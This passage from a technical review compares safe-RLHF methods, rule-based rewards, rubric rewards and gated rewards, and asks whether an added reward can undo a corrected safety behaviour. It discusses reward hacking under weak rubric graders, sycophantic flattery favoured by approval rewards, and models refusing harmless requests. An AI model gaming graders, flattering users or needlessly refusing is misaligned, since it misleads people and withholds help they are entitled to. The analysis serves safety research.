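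A model that meets the limit in training can still exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the finished model must pass. Their method, HC-RLHF, first splits the prompts into two sets. It trains on one set with a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of the cost} \;\le\; \tau$$

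The number $K$ depends on the required confidence and the amount of data, and $\tau$ is the limit. The trained model then answers the prompts in the other set. From these $m$ answers, a program calculates an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \text{average cost} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation in the test and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the result is "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

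Suppose the limit is zero, the required confidence is 90%, and 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 5. The upper confidence bound on the average is about +0.1, so the model fails even though its measured average is below the limit. With an average of −0.5, it would pass.

The method limits the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit to at most $\delta$, here 10%. It does not limit the cost of individual answers. If half of 4,000 test answers cost −10 and half cost +5, the upper bound on the average cost is about −2.35, and the model passes even though half its answers are unsafe. The pessimistic constraint in training makes such a mixture less likely because it penalises a wide spread of costs, but it also penalises spread caused by unusually safe answers.

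Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$, and none returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. However, every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training worked, but they don't show that the test catches bad models.

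In another comparison, on Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7. At −9 and −12, only Safe RLHF exceeded the limit, though each setting was run only once. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts for harmlessness and rated HC-RLHF's answer better on 46 and Safe RLHF's better on 29, with 25 ties.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF used to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. High confidence that the cost score is below zero therefore doesn't show that people would call the answers safe.

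A developer who adds a reward later can still use the test as a check before release. A model whose average cost had drifted over the limit would probably fail, even if no one had noticed the drift. The developer has to run the test again on each new model. Retraining until some model passes on the same held-out prompts would invalidate the probability statement, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. The statement also applies only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, so it no longer holds if harmful requests become more common.

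### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts a model's answers from lowest to highest cost and compares them, position by position, with a reference model's sorted answers. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new model's cost is no higher at any position. Its median answer, worst 5% and worst 1% would then each be at least as safe as the reference model's.

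Dominance is hard to train for directly, so RAD adds up the improvements:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, and $w(q)$ is the weight given to that position. The plus sign means that only improvements enter the sum. The developer sets $\kappa$, the total improvement required.

During training, the program samples answers, sorts them by cost and calculates how much a change at each position would affect the sum. A technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible, smooths this calculation so that training can use it. Each answer then receives a bonus for every position whose cost is equal to or higher than its own, and a multiplier adjusts the size of the bonus until the model meets the constraint.

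The sum ignores positions where the new model is worse, so large improvements on some answers can still compensate for more harm in others. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for half its answers and 2 for the other half, and the new model's are −20 and 5. The lower half adds an improvement of 10 to the sum, which is enough for a $\kappa$ of 10 even though the upper half became more harmful. The guarantee of lower risk therefore holds in full only if no position gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and report that training typically comes close to satisfying it.

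Putting the weight on the worst answers helps. One way to do this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which counts only the positions above a chosen point. If it counted only the upper half in this example, the improvement would be zero and the model would fail.

The experiments, with Qwen2.5-3B and three runs per method, suggest that this weighting matters more than the comparison of distributions. According to the cost model, 97% of answers were safe with CVaR weights and 93% with Safe RLHF. With equal weights on every position, 92% were safe, no better than Safe RLHF.

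The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. Three milder weightings that also emphasised the worst answers reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. This gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was clearer for one of the milder weightings, at 28.0% to 19.9%.

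RAD pools the costs from all prompts before sorting them, so a new reward could move harm from practical questions to distressed users without changing the sorted list. The constraint is also poorly suited to preserving a corrected behaviour. If the developer makes the corrected model the new reference and asks only that nothing get worse, $\kappa$ is zero. A sum of improvements can never be negative, so every model meets that constraint, even one that is more harmful throughout. The developer would have to keep the original, unsafe model as the reference or constrain the deteriorations instead.

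### A fixed penalty on violations

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which its researchers revised in June 2026, drops the moving multiplier. It trains on

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\theta)\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ is fixed. There is no penalty while the average is within the limit.

This differs from an ordinary weighted sum, which penalises cost at every level. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise fixed weights in a sum because they set a trade-off rather than a required level. They exempt penalties on violations, which still specify the level the model has to meet.

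A penalty on violations is exact if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that this holds for each policy update if the penalty is at least as large as the constrained problem's largest Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier measures how much reward a model could gain by exceeding the limit by one unit, so a larger penalty per unit outweighs that gain.

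The penalty needs a sharp corner at the limit. A quadratic penalty is almost zero for a very small violation, so the model always exceeds the limit slightly. As *CSPO* (2026) notes, a smooth penalty like this typically becomes exact only as its weight grows without bound.

Nobody knows the required multiplier in advance, and an added reward can raise it. In the example with distressed users, the added reward raised the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.7. A fixed penalty of 2 would have enforced the limit of −1 before the addition. With the same penalty afterwards, the average cost would be −0.3, which is over the limit, and the answers to distressed users would have an average cost of +0.9.

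Starting with an enormous penalty is a poor solution because it also magnifies errors in the policy updates. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during each update, which brings back a weight that changes during training.

The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* guarantees that the violation is at most $\epsilon$, not that it is zero, if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This holds because a penalty larger than $R_{\max}$ would outweigh any possible gain in reward. In practice, the paper sets $\lambda$ to 20 without using $R_{\max}$. If rewards could reach 10, the theorem would guarantee only that the average cost is no more than 0.5 over the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a second reward of the same size would double that bound to 1, which guarantees nothing. Actual violations may be much smaller, but the theorem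 does not guarantee that.

Safe answers can still compensate for unsafe ones, because the penalty depends on the average cost of a batch. The researchers acknowledge this and say that enforcing safety on every answer would make training brittle, although their introduction calls guarantees for each answer essential against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Their cost score limits the problem because it is an estimated probability of harm, so the safest possible answer scores 0 and cannot contribute a credit of −10.

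The thresholds listed in the training settings are −0.4 and −0.5, which an average probability can never meet because it can't be negative. If these values are taken literally, the penalty would never switch off, and the method would be an ordinary weighted sum. If the signs are reversed, the penalty stops once the average estimated probability of harm falls to 40% or 50%, which is a very loose limit.

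Even so, the trained models did well. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks, human reviewers judged 8.5% of the answers unsafe, compared with 43% for Safe RLHF. The researchers also tested their two changes, the new penalty and a new cost model, separately:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, on violations | 67.5% | 62.5% |
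| New | Adjustable | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed, on violations | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped alone, and together they helped far more. But the researchers had chosen the penalty weight by trying several values. When it varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks were still unsafe. Fixing it at 30 made all the answers safe but many of them much less helpful. A developer who added a reward might have to repeat this search, as with a weighted sum.

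### Does the cost model react to keywords?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a user asks how to get information from government databases by deceiving people. The answer is a refusal that describes the practice as dangerous and unethical, yet the cost model rates the refusal unsafe.

On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, the cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The replacement, a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels, was trained on the same data. It flagged 22 of the safe answers and missed 8 of the unsafe ones. Another test used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Of the Safe RLHF model's answers to these prompts, human reviewers found 400 appropriate,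 the old cost model accepted only 32, and the new classifier accepted 412.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues, whose cost models matched about 85% to 96% of safety labels, compared with only 58% on the 1,000 examples. The two papers may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs between safe and unsafe. The examples suggest that alarming words raise the score, but a badly placed cut-off would also flag most safe answers, whatever their wording.

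The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. It argues that comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero because they outnumber labels, since five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels. In its example, a safe answer gets a cost of about +0.1 because it is repeatedly ranked as less safe than another safe answer. But in the Safe RLHF loss, every comparison comes with a label term for each of its two answers. Repeating the calculation with one label term per comparison gives the answer a cost of −0.45, which correctly classifies it as safe.

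### Learning directly from comparisons

According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, training Safe RLHF's three models takes a lot of memory and computation. Constrained versions of DPO, such as SafeDPO, avoid much of this by learning directly from comparisons. Models trained this way cannot adapt to a later reward without retraining, because their weights already contain the balance between helpfulness and harm.

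The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged. It samples answers to a small set of prompts and searches for the cost multiplier at which the average cost would meet the limit. The language model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost. A developer could add a reward to this score and repeat the search without retraining the language model. However, writing several answers for every reply takes more computation, and the limit still applies only to the average, so individual answers can exceed it.

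## Do rule-based rewards take safety out of the sum?

No. In the method that OpenAI published, rule-based rewards are extra terms in a weighted sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, train on the total

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, normally one trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each $\phi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 for one feature of the answer, such as the probability that it contains an apology, and $w_i$ is its weight. Because the terms are added, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the rules.

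The method differs from other weighted sums in how the developer chooses the weights. A short program searches for weights that, with the reward model used in training, make the total reward rank a set of example answers correctly. If the reward model changes, the developer can rerun the program.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

The rules do some of the work of human annotators, who fill gaps in their instructions with their own judgement. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such mistakes or changing the policy often means collecting new labels.

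Mu and colleagues start from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories, and their simplified version covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three types of response:

- A hard refusal gives a brief apology, says that the model can't help, and adds nothing else. It suits requests for criminal advice.
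- A soft refusal also acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help. It suits users who ask about harming themselves.
- Everything else calls for compliance, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

The researchers break these policies into 21 true-or-false propositions about an answer, such as that it contains disallowed content, is judgmental toward the user or fully answers the request. Another language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature. The propositions are narrow because language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

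Rules then combine the propositions into ranks. In a simplified version for hard refusals, an ideal answer declines without judging the user, a less good answer declines judgementally, and an unacceptable one complies. For a harmless request, a helpful answer is ideal and a refusal is unacceptable. The full system has five classes, including separate ones for illogical answers and disallowed content. The probability of each class is also a feature, which brings the total to 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

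The method needed only 518 answers with human labels, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

### Fitting the weights

To fit the weights, a developer needs good and bad answers to the same prompt, which a language model can write. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, Mu and colleagues had a model write one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. They did this for about 6,700 prompts, and automatic filters checked that each answer had the intended features. The rules determine the ranking, so nobody had to rank the answers by hand.

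The program then minimises a hinge loss over pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)\big]$$

The loss for a pair is zero if the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Training changes only the weights on the rules and leaves the reward model fixed.

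Suppose a user asks for malicious code to hide in a website. The scores below are invented. Each answer belongs to one class with certainty, so the rule reward equals the weight on that class.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 1.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| Judgemental refusal | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Working malicious code | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

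The helpfulness score alone ranks the answers in the reverse of the correct order, with an average loss of 2.33 per pair. With the fitted weights, each answer scores one point higher than the next, and the loss is zero.

All prompts of the same response type share these weights. If the code's helpfulness score were more than 4 points above the polite refusal's on some other prompt, the code would still rank above the refusal. The program can only find the weights that work best across the whole set.

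Larger weights would make the ranking safer but outweigh the reward model. Mu and colleagues therefore penalise large weights as strongly as they can without causing more ranking errors. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should enforce safety preferences without affecting the total more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

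Before reinforcement learning, the researchers tested the total reward on held-out examples. The helpfulness model alone did not separate perfect refusals from flawed ones or from disallowed content. With the rules and the largest grader, a worse answer outranked the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for harmless requests.

### Safer than no safety training, less cautious than human labels

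Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model comparable in size to GPT-4. The first used only helpfulness data, the second added human safety labels, and the third added the rules. Researchers from the team, who could not see which model had written each response, judged responses to 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
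|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either of them is low. The rules clearly gave a better balance than the human labels, which made the model refuse about 15% of harmless requests. The rules' lead over the helpfulness-only model is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two scores.

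That small lead understates the gain in safety, because most of the prompts were harmless and unlikely to lead to disallowed content. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided disallowed content 69.34% of the time, the human-label model 99.82% and the rule-based model 96.03%. This grading used the same kind of propositions as the training. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, ranked the models in the same order but with smaller gaps, at 85.67%, 98.76% and 95.19%.

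The rules accounted for only part of this improvement, because the rule-based model had also learned from the ideal synthetic answers before reinforcement learning. The researchers separated the two effects in a smaller model, which took about 0.5% as much computation to train. Its F1 was 89.9 with helpfulness data only, 92.3 with the synthetic answers but no rules, 92.2 with the rules but no synthetic answers, and 94.1 with both.

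### The same rules with three reward models

The experiment most relevant to changed rewards used this smaller model. Mu and colleagues combined the rules with three reward models: one trained only for helpfulness, one that also used the human safety labels, and one that used outdated safety data.

| Reward model | F1 without rules | F1 with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 89.9 | 94.1 |
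| With human safety labels | 85.7 | 93.9 |
| With outdated safety data | 87.7 | 94.2 |

The three reward models had different faults, but with the rules, all three runs finished within 0.3 points of each other. The fitting program takes the reward model as an input, so each combination presumably had its own weights. The similar results are good evidence that refitting the weights can compensate for a change elsewhere in the sum.

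However, F1 does not show a loss in safety. With the human-label reward model, adding the rules raised the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse from 75.3% to 91.7%, but lowered the share of answers without disallowed content from 99.3% to 96.2%. Disallowed content became about five times as common, even though the added reward was itself a safety reward. Most developers would probably accept this trade, but the method set no limit on how much safety could fall.

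(The paper's table of raw results seems to have the headings of these two columns swapped. As printed, the human-label model would be the less safe and more willing one, which contradicts the text. The rows for the outdated data match the text only as printed. Both measures improved for that model under either reading, one from 80.1% to 90.8% and the other from 96.8% to 97.9%.)

The researchers trained every combination separately. They did not continue training an already safe model with a changed reward, so the experiment can't show whether a corrected behaviour would survive that.

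They also compared the fitted weights with hand-set weights, which ranged from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. A second set of hand-set weights used ten times these values.

| Weights | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
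| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

The fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals and better style, while the hand-set weights were somewhat safer. The differences in F1 are close to the standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9, so fitting did not produce a much better model here. Its main advantage is that a developer can repeat it without more trial and error.

### When someone adds another reward

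Suppose the developer in the example adds a reward for user approval. The user wanted the code, so the code gains 2.5 points and the refusals gain nothing.

| Answer | Total before | Total after, old weights | Total after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Judgemental refusal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Working malicious code | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

With the old weights, training would now favour the malicious code, as it would with any other fixed penalty. But the developer can find this out before training by scoring the stored examples with the new total. Refitting then changes the weight on disallowed content from −2 to −4.5 and restores the original order. According to Mu and colleagues, fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough for a low error rate.

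The protection comes from checking and refitting the weights, and it works only if someone repeats this after every change to the other rewards. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, the weights do not change during training, because they are fitted beforehand to synthetic answers. If the language model starts producing a new kind of answer that the approval reward scores too highly, the weights will not adjust to correct for it.

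The ranking check also misses some forms of dilution. GRPO divides scores by their spread, which doesn't change their order, so the check still passes even if a new reward has halved the effective weight on the rules. A change in the mix of prompts can also dilute safety training. Mu and colleagues found that models generally became safer as they saw more safety prompts during reinforcement learning. If a new reward brings its own prompts and the run stays the same length, safety prompts make up a smaller share of training, and refitting the weights doesn't change that share.

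Another difficulty is knowing which examples to include. OpenAI found its goblin habit by comparing how individual rewards scored pairs of answers, much as the ranking check does, but only after the habit had spread. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such preferences earlier. The method trains a language model to write grading instructions that reproduce a reward model's choices, so people can read what the reward model favours. For one reward model, based on preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users, the instructions favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and had a confident, affirming tone. They also rated concrete results highly, even with minor inaccuracies.

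A developer who read this before adding such a reward would know to test it on examples of flattery. The description is only approximate, since the instructions matched this reward model's choices about 76% of the time. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether removing a criterion from the instructions would reliably remove the behaviour from a model trained on them.

OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o came after that statement. A rule applies only to the behaviour it describes, and the published propositions cover judgemental, threatening and insulting language but not flattery. OpenAI's production rules may have been broader than the published ones.

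Outside training, OpenAI also checks text against written policies. Its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model for this purpose, describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner that lets the company change its safety policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. A new training reward does not change the weights of a separate checker like this, although the model trained on that reward may produce more bad answers for the checker to catch.

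### What a rule can judge

Rule-based rewards depend on how accurately the grader applies the rules. In Mu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy rose from 43.78% for the smallest grader to 93.63% for the largest. The largest identified threatening language correctly 99.60% of the time, but it was right only 82.90% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. With larger graders, the trained model refused fewer harmless requests, while its safety stayed about the same.

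OpenAI acknowledges that rules are hard to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggests leaving those to human feedback. Sycophancy is partly subjective. A grader can easily tell whether an answer praises the user's business plan, but it has to judge the plan itself to tell whether the praise is deserved.

Where a rule is easy to judge, applying it directly avoids relying on a reward model to learn it from examples. Training with OpenAI's first reward model with human safety labels produced a language model that refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, which shows that a small addition to the data can do as much damage as a new reward. The researchers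 discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and they had to add bad refusals to the data and train again. A rule can penalize a needless refusal as soon as the model produces one.

### From safety rules to rubrics

Many researchers now use rubrics, which extend the idea of rule-based rewards beyond safety. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of plain-language criteria for a given prompt. The rubric for a medical question might have one criterion for naming the right drug and another for warning about its side effects.

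The usual rubric reward is again a weighted sum. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, if all the weights are positive, it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if a language model judges that the answer meets criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. The division holds the total weight constant, so new criteria dilute the old ones. GRPO cancels this division, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, but new criteria can still dilute the old ones by widening the spread of scores.

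Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, then used three stronger models as judges to check the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or when it implied a required statement without making it.

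A stronger grader did not fully solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and concision got worse. The rubrics mostly rewarded including content and did not specify important failures. Training could weaken a corrected behaviour in the same way if no criterion mentions it.

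### Rubric weights that change during training

Some newer methods do adjust the weights as training proceeds. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, reduce the weight on criteria that the model already meets and raise it on the others, keeping the total constant. If $P_k$ is the degree to which the model's better answers meet criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, the new weight is proportional to

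$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The better of their two versions beat the best fixed weights in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models and six benchmarks. The average gains ranged from 1.38 to 2.50 points. The benchmarks tested writing, emotional intelligence, science and health, but not whether models refused harmful requests.

A drawback of this rule is that it gives little weight to a behaviour once it has been corrected. Suppose a safety criterion and a newly added one start with equal weights, and the model meets them to degrees of 0.95 and 0.5 respectively. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the safety criterion then has 1% as much weight as the new one. If safety falls to 0.8, this rises to 16%. The weight responds to the relapse, as a Lagrange multiplier would, but the rule sets no required level of safety at which the decline must stop.

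*MetaRubric* (2026) also shifts weight towards criteria that the model fails, but aims to preserve the rubric's priorities. It divides criteria into four levels of severity, from nice-to-have features to things an answer must never contain, and gives each level a larger starting weight than the one below. A single criterion applies to too few answers to measure its failure rate reliably, so the method groups similar criteria. At the end of each training stage, a separate round of grading measures how often the model fails each group. This could protect serious safety criteria better than reweighting by performance alone, but it also sets no fixed limit on failures.

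### Do the improvements survive later training?

*RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, calls this use underexplored. In the broadest safety experiment, OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote criteria for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested these traits, then compared the model with one trained for as long on the usual data alone.

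The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other safety and health evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations the researchers checked, whereas trait training had significantly improved results on seven of them. The gains therefore depended on the reward criteria and not on the new conversations alone.

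Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. This tests whether good behaviour survives later training that works against it, though it is not the same as adding a reward. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

| Drop in score after harmful fine-tuning | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
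|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The trait-trained model still lost much of its medical quality, which the fine-tuning directly targeted, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

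## Can objectives be kept apart by gates, products or separate training?

In a weighted sum, a high enough score for helpfulness can offset a poor score for harmlessness. Some laboratories have tried to prevent this with gates, products or separate training. A gate counts one score only if another passes a test. A product multiplies the scores, so a zero in one makes the result zero. Separate training produces one copy of the model for each objective and then merges the copies.

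### One pair of answers

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. A careful answer declines and suggests ways to talk to the partner about the user's concerns, while a harmful one explains how to get into the partner's phone. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | User approval $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
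| Harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gate in this example gives an answer its helpfulness score if its safety score is at least 0.5, and zero otherwise. The developer starts with only helpfulness and safety, then adds approval.

| Reward | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $h+s$ | 1.6 | 1.1 | Careful |
| Gate | 0.6 | 0 | Careful |
| Product, $hs$ | 0.6 | 0.18 | Careful |
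| Sum with approval, $h+s+a$ | 1.7 | 2.0 | Harmful |
| Gate, approval outside | 0.7 | 0.9 | Harmful |
| Gate, approval inside | 0.7 | 0 | Careful |
| Product, approval outside, $hs+a$ | 0.7 | 1.08 | Harmful |
| Product, approval inside, $(h+a)s$ | 0.7 | 0.36 | Careful |
| Product, approval as a third factor, $hsa$ | 0.06 | 0.16 | Harmful |

If the developer adds approval outside the gate or the product, the harmful answer gets full credit for approval and ranks first. If the developer puts approval inside, it counts only to the extent that the answer is safe, and the careful answer still ranks first.

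Multiplying by approval as a third factor also fails, because low approval reduces the careful answer's score more than low safety reduces the harmful one's. A product still allows trade-offs, because its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. These trade-offs are in proportions rather than points, so doubling the helpfulness score makes up for halving the safety score, and only a safety score of exactly zero rules an answer out.

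A reward inside the gate can still undo a behaviour that the gate doesn't test. Suppose both answers to another prompt are perfectly safe, but one is honest ($h = 0.7$, $a = 0.2$) and the other flatters the user ($h = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$). Both pass the safety gate, so if approval is inside it, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 0.9. To protect a correction for flattery, the developer needs to add a flattery test to the gate.

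### From Llama 2 to a mixture of judges

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used an early example of a gate to train Meta's open chat model. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. An answer received only its safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit unsafe answers or if that score was low. All other answers received their helpfulness score.

No amount of helpfulness could therefore make up for harm on a safety prompt. But the safety model also had to score everything else about those answers, such as whether a refusal was useful to the user. According to Stanford lecture slides, 10% of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, which helped it tell two safe answers apart.

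Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, also from Meta, replaced the single safety test with several pass-or-fail checks, which they call a mixture of judges. Some judges are programs that run code against tests or check that an answer has the requested number of paragraphs. Others are language models that look for unsafe content, false claims or needless refusals. An answer that fails any judge assigned to its prompt gets nothing:

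$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt, so the reward estimates the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the baseline. This puts different reward models on a common scale. It also keeps the reward of a passing answer above zero. Raw scores can be negative, so a passing answer with a score of −2 would rank below a failing answer with 0.

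Xu and colleagues also divided the prompts into five tasks: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and coding, engagement, and harmful requests. Each task had its own combination of judges. The first three tasks shared one reward model for helpfulness, while engagement and harmful requests each had a separate one. The researchers argue that treating the tasks separately lets each pursue its own goal without interference from the others. But all five tasks train the same model, and each training step adds up their updates with weights $\rho_l$ that the developer fixes in advance:

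$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{l} \rho_l\, g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the update from task $l$ and $\alpha$ the step size. The weighted sum has moved from the scores to the updates. The safety judge checked only the answers to harmful requests, so what the engagement reward taught on other prompts did not have to pass it.

The experiment used the open model Llama 3.0 70B. As one baseline, Xu and colleagues trained a model with ordinary PPO and a single reward model fitted to all the comparisons together. The gated results below come from the version closest to ordinary reinforcement learning.

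| | Before reinforcement learning | PPO, no judges | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| Engagement score | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 16% | 12% | 4% |

PPO's coding scores collapsed, but the model still solved 62% and 66% of the problems when the prompt contained four worked examples. It could probably still write the programs but had stopped giving them in a usable form. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from their own method, its coding scores also began to fall after about 180 of the 600 steps, which is good evidence that the gate prevented the collapse.

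The evidence on safety is weaker. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3% to 5% while needless refusals fell by three quarters. With the same judges, one other way of updating the model gave 2% unsafe answers and 12% needless refusals, and another gave 1% and 24%. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, violations shrink towards zero as training continues, but the proof does not guarantee a particular level of safety for a model that is trained for 600 steps and then given new prompts.

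### A user-approval reward outside the gate

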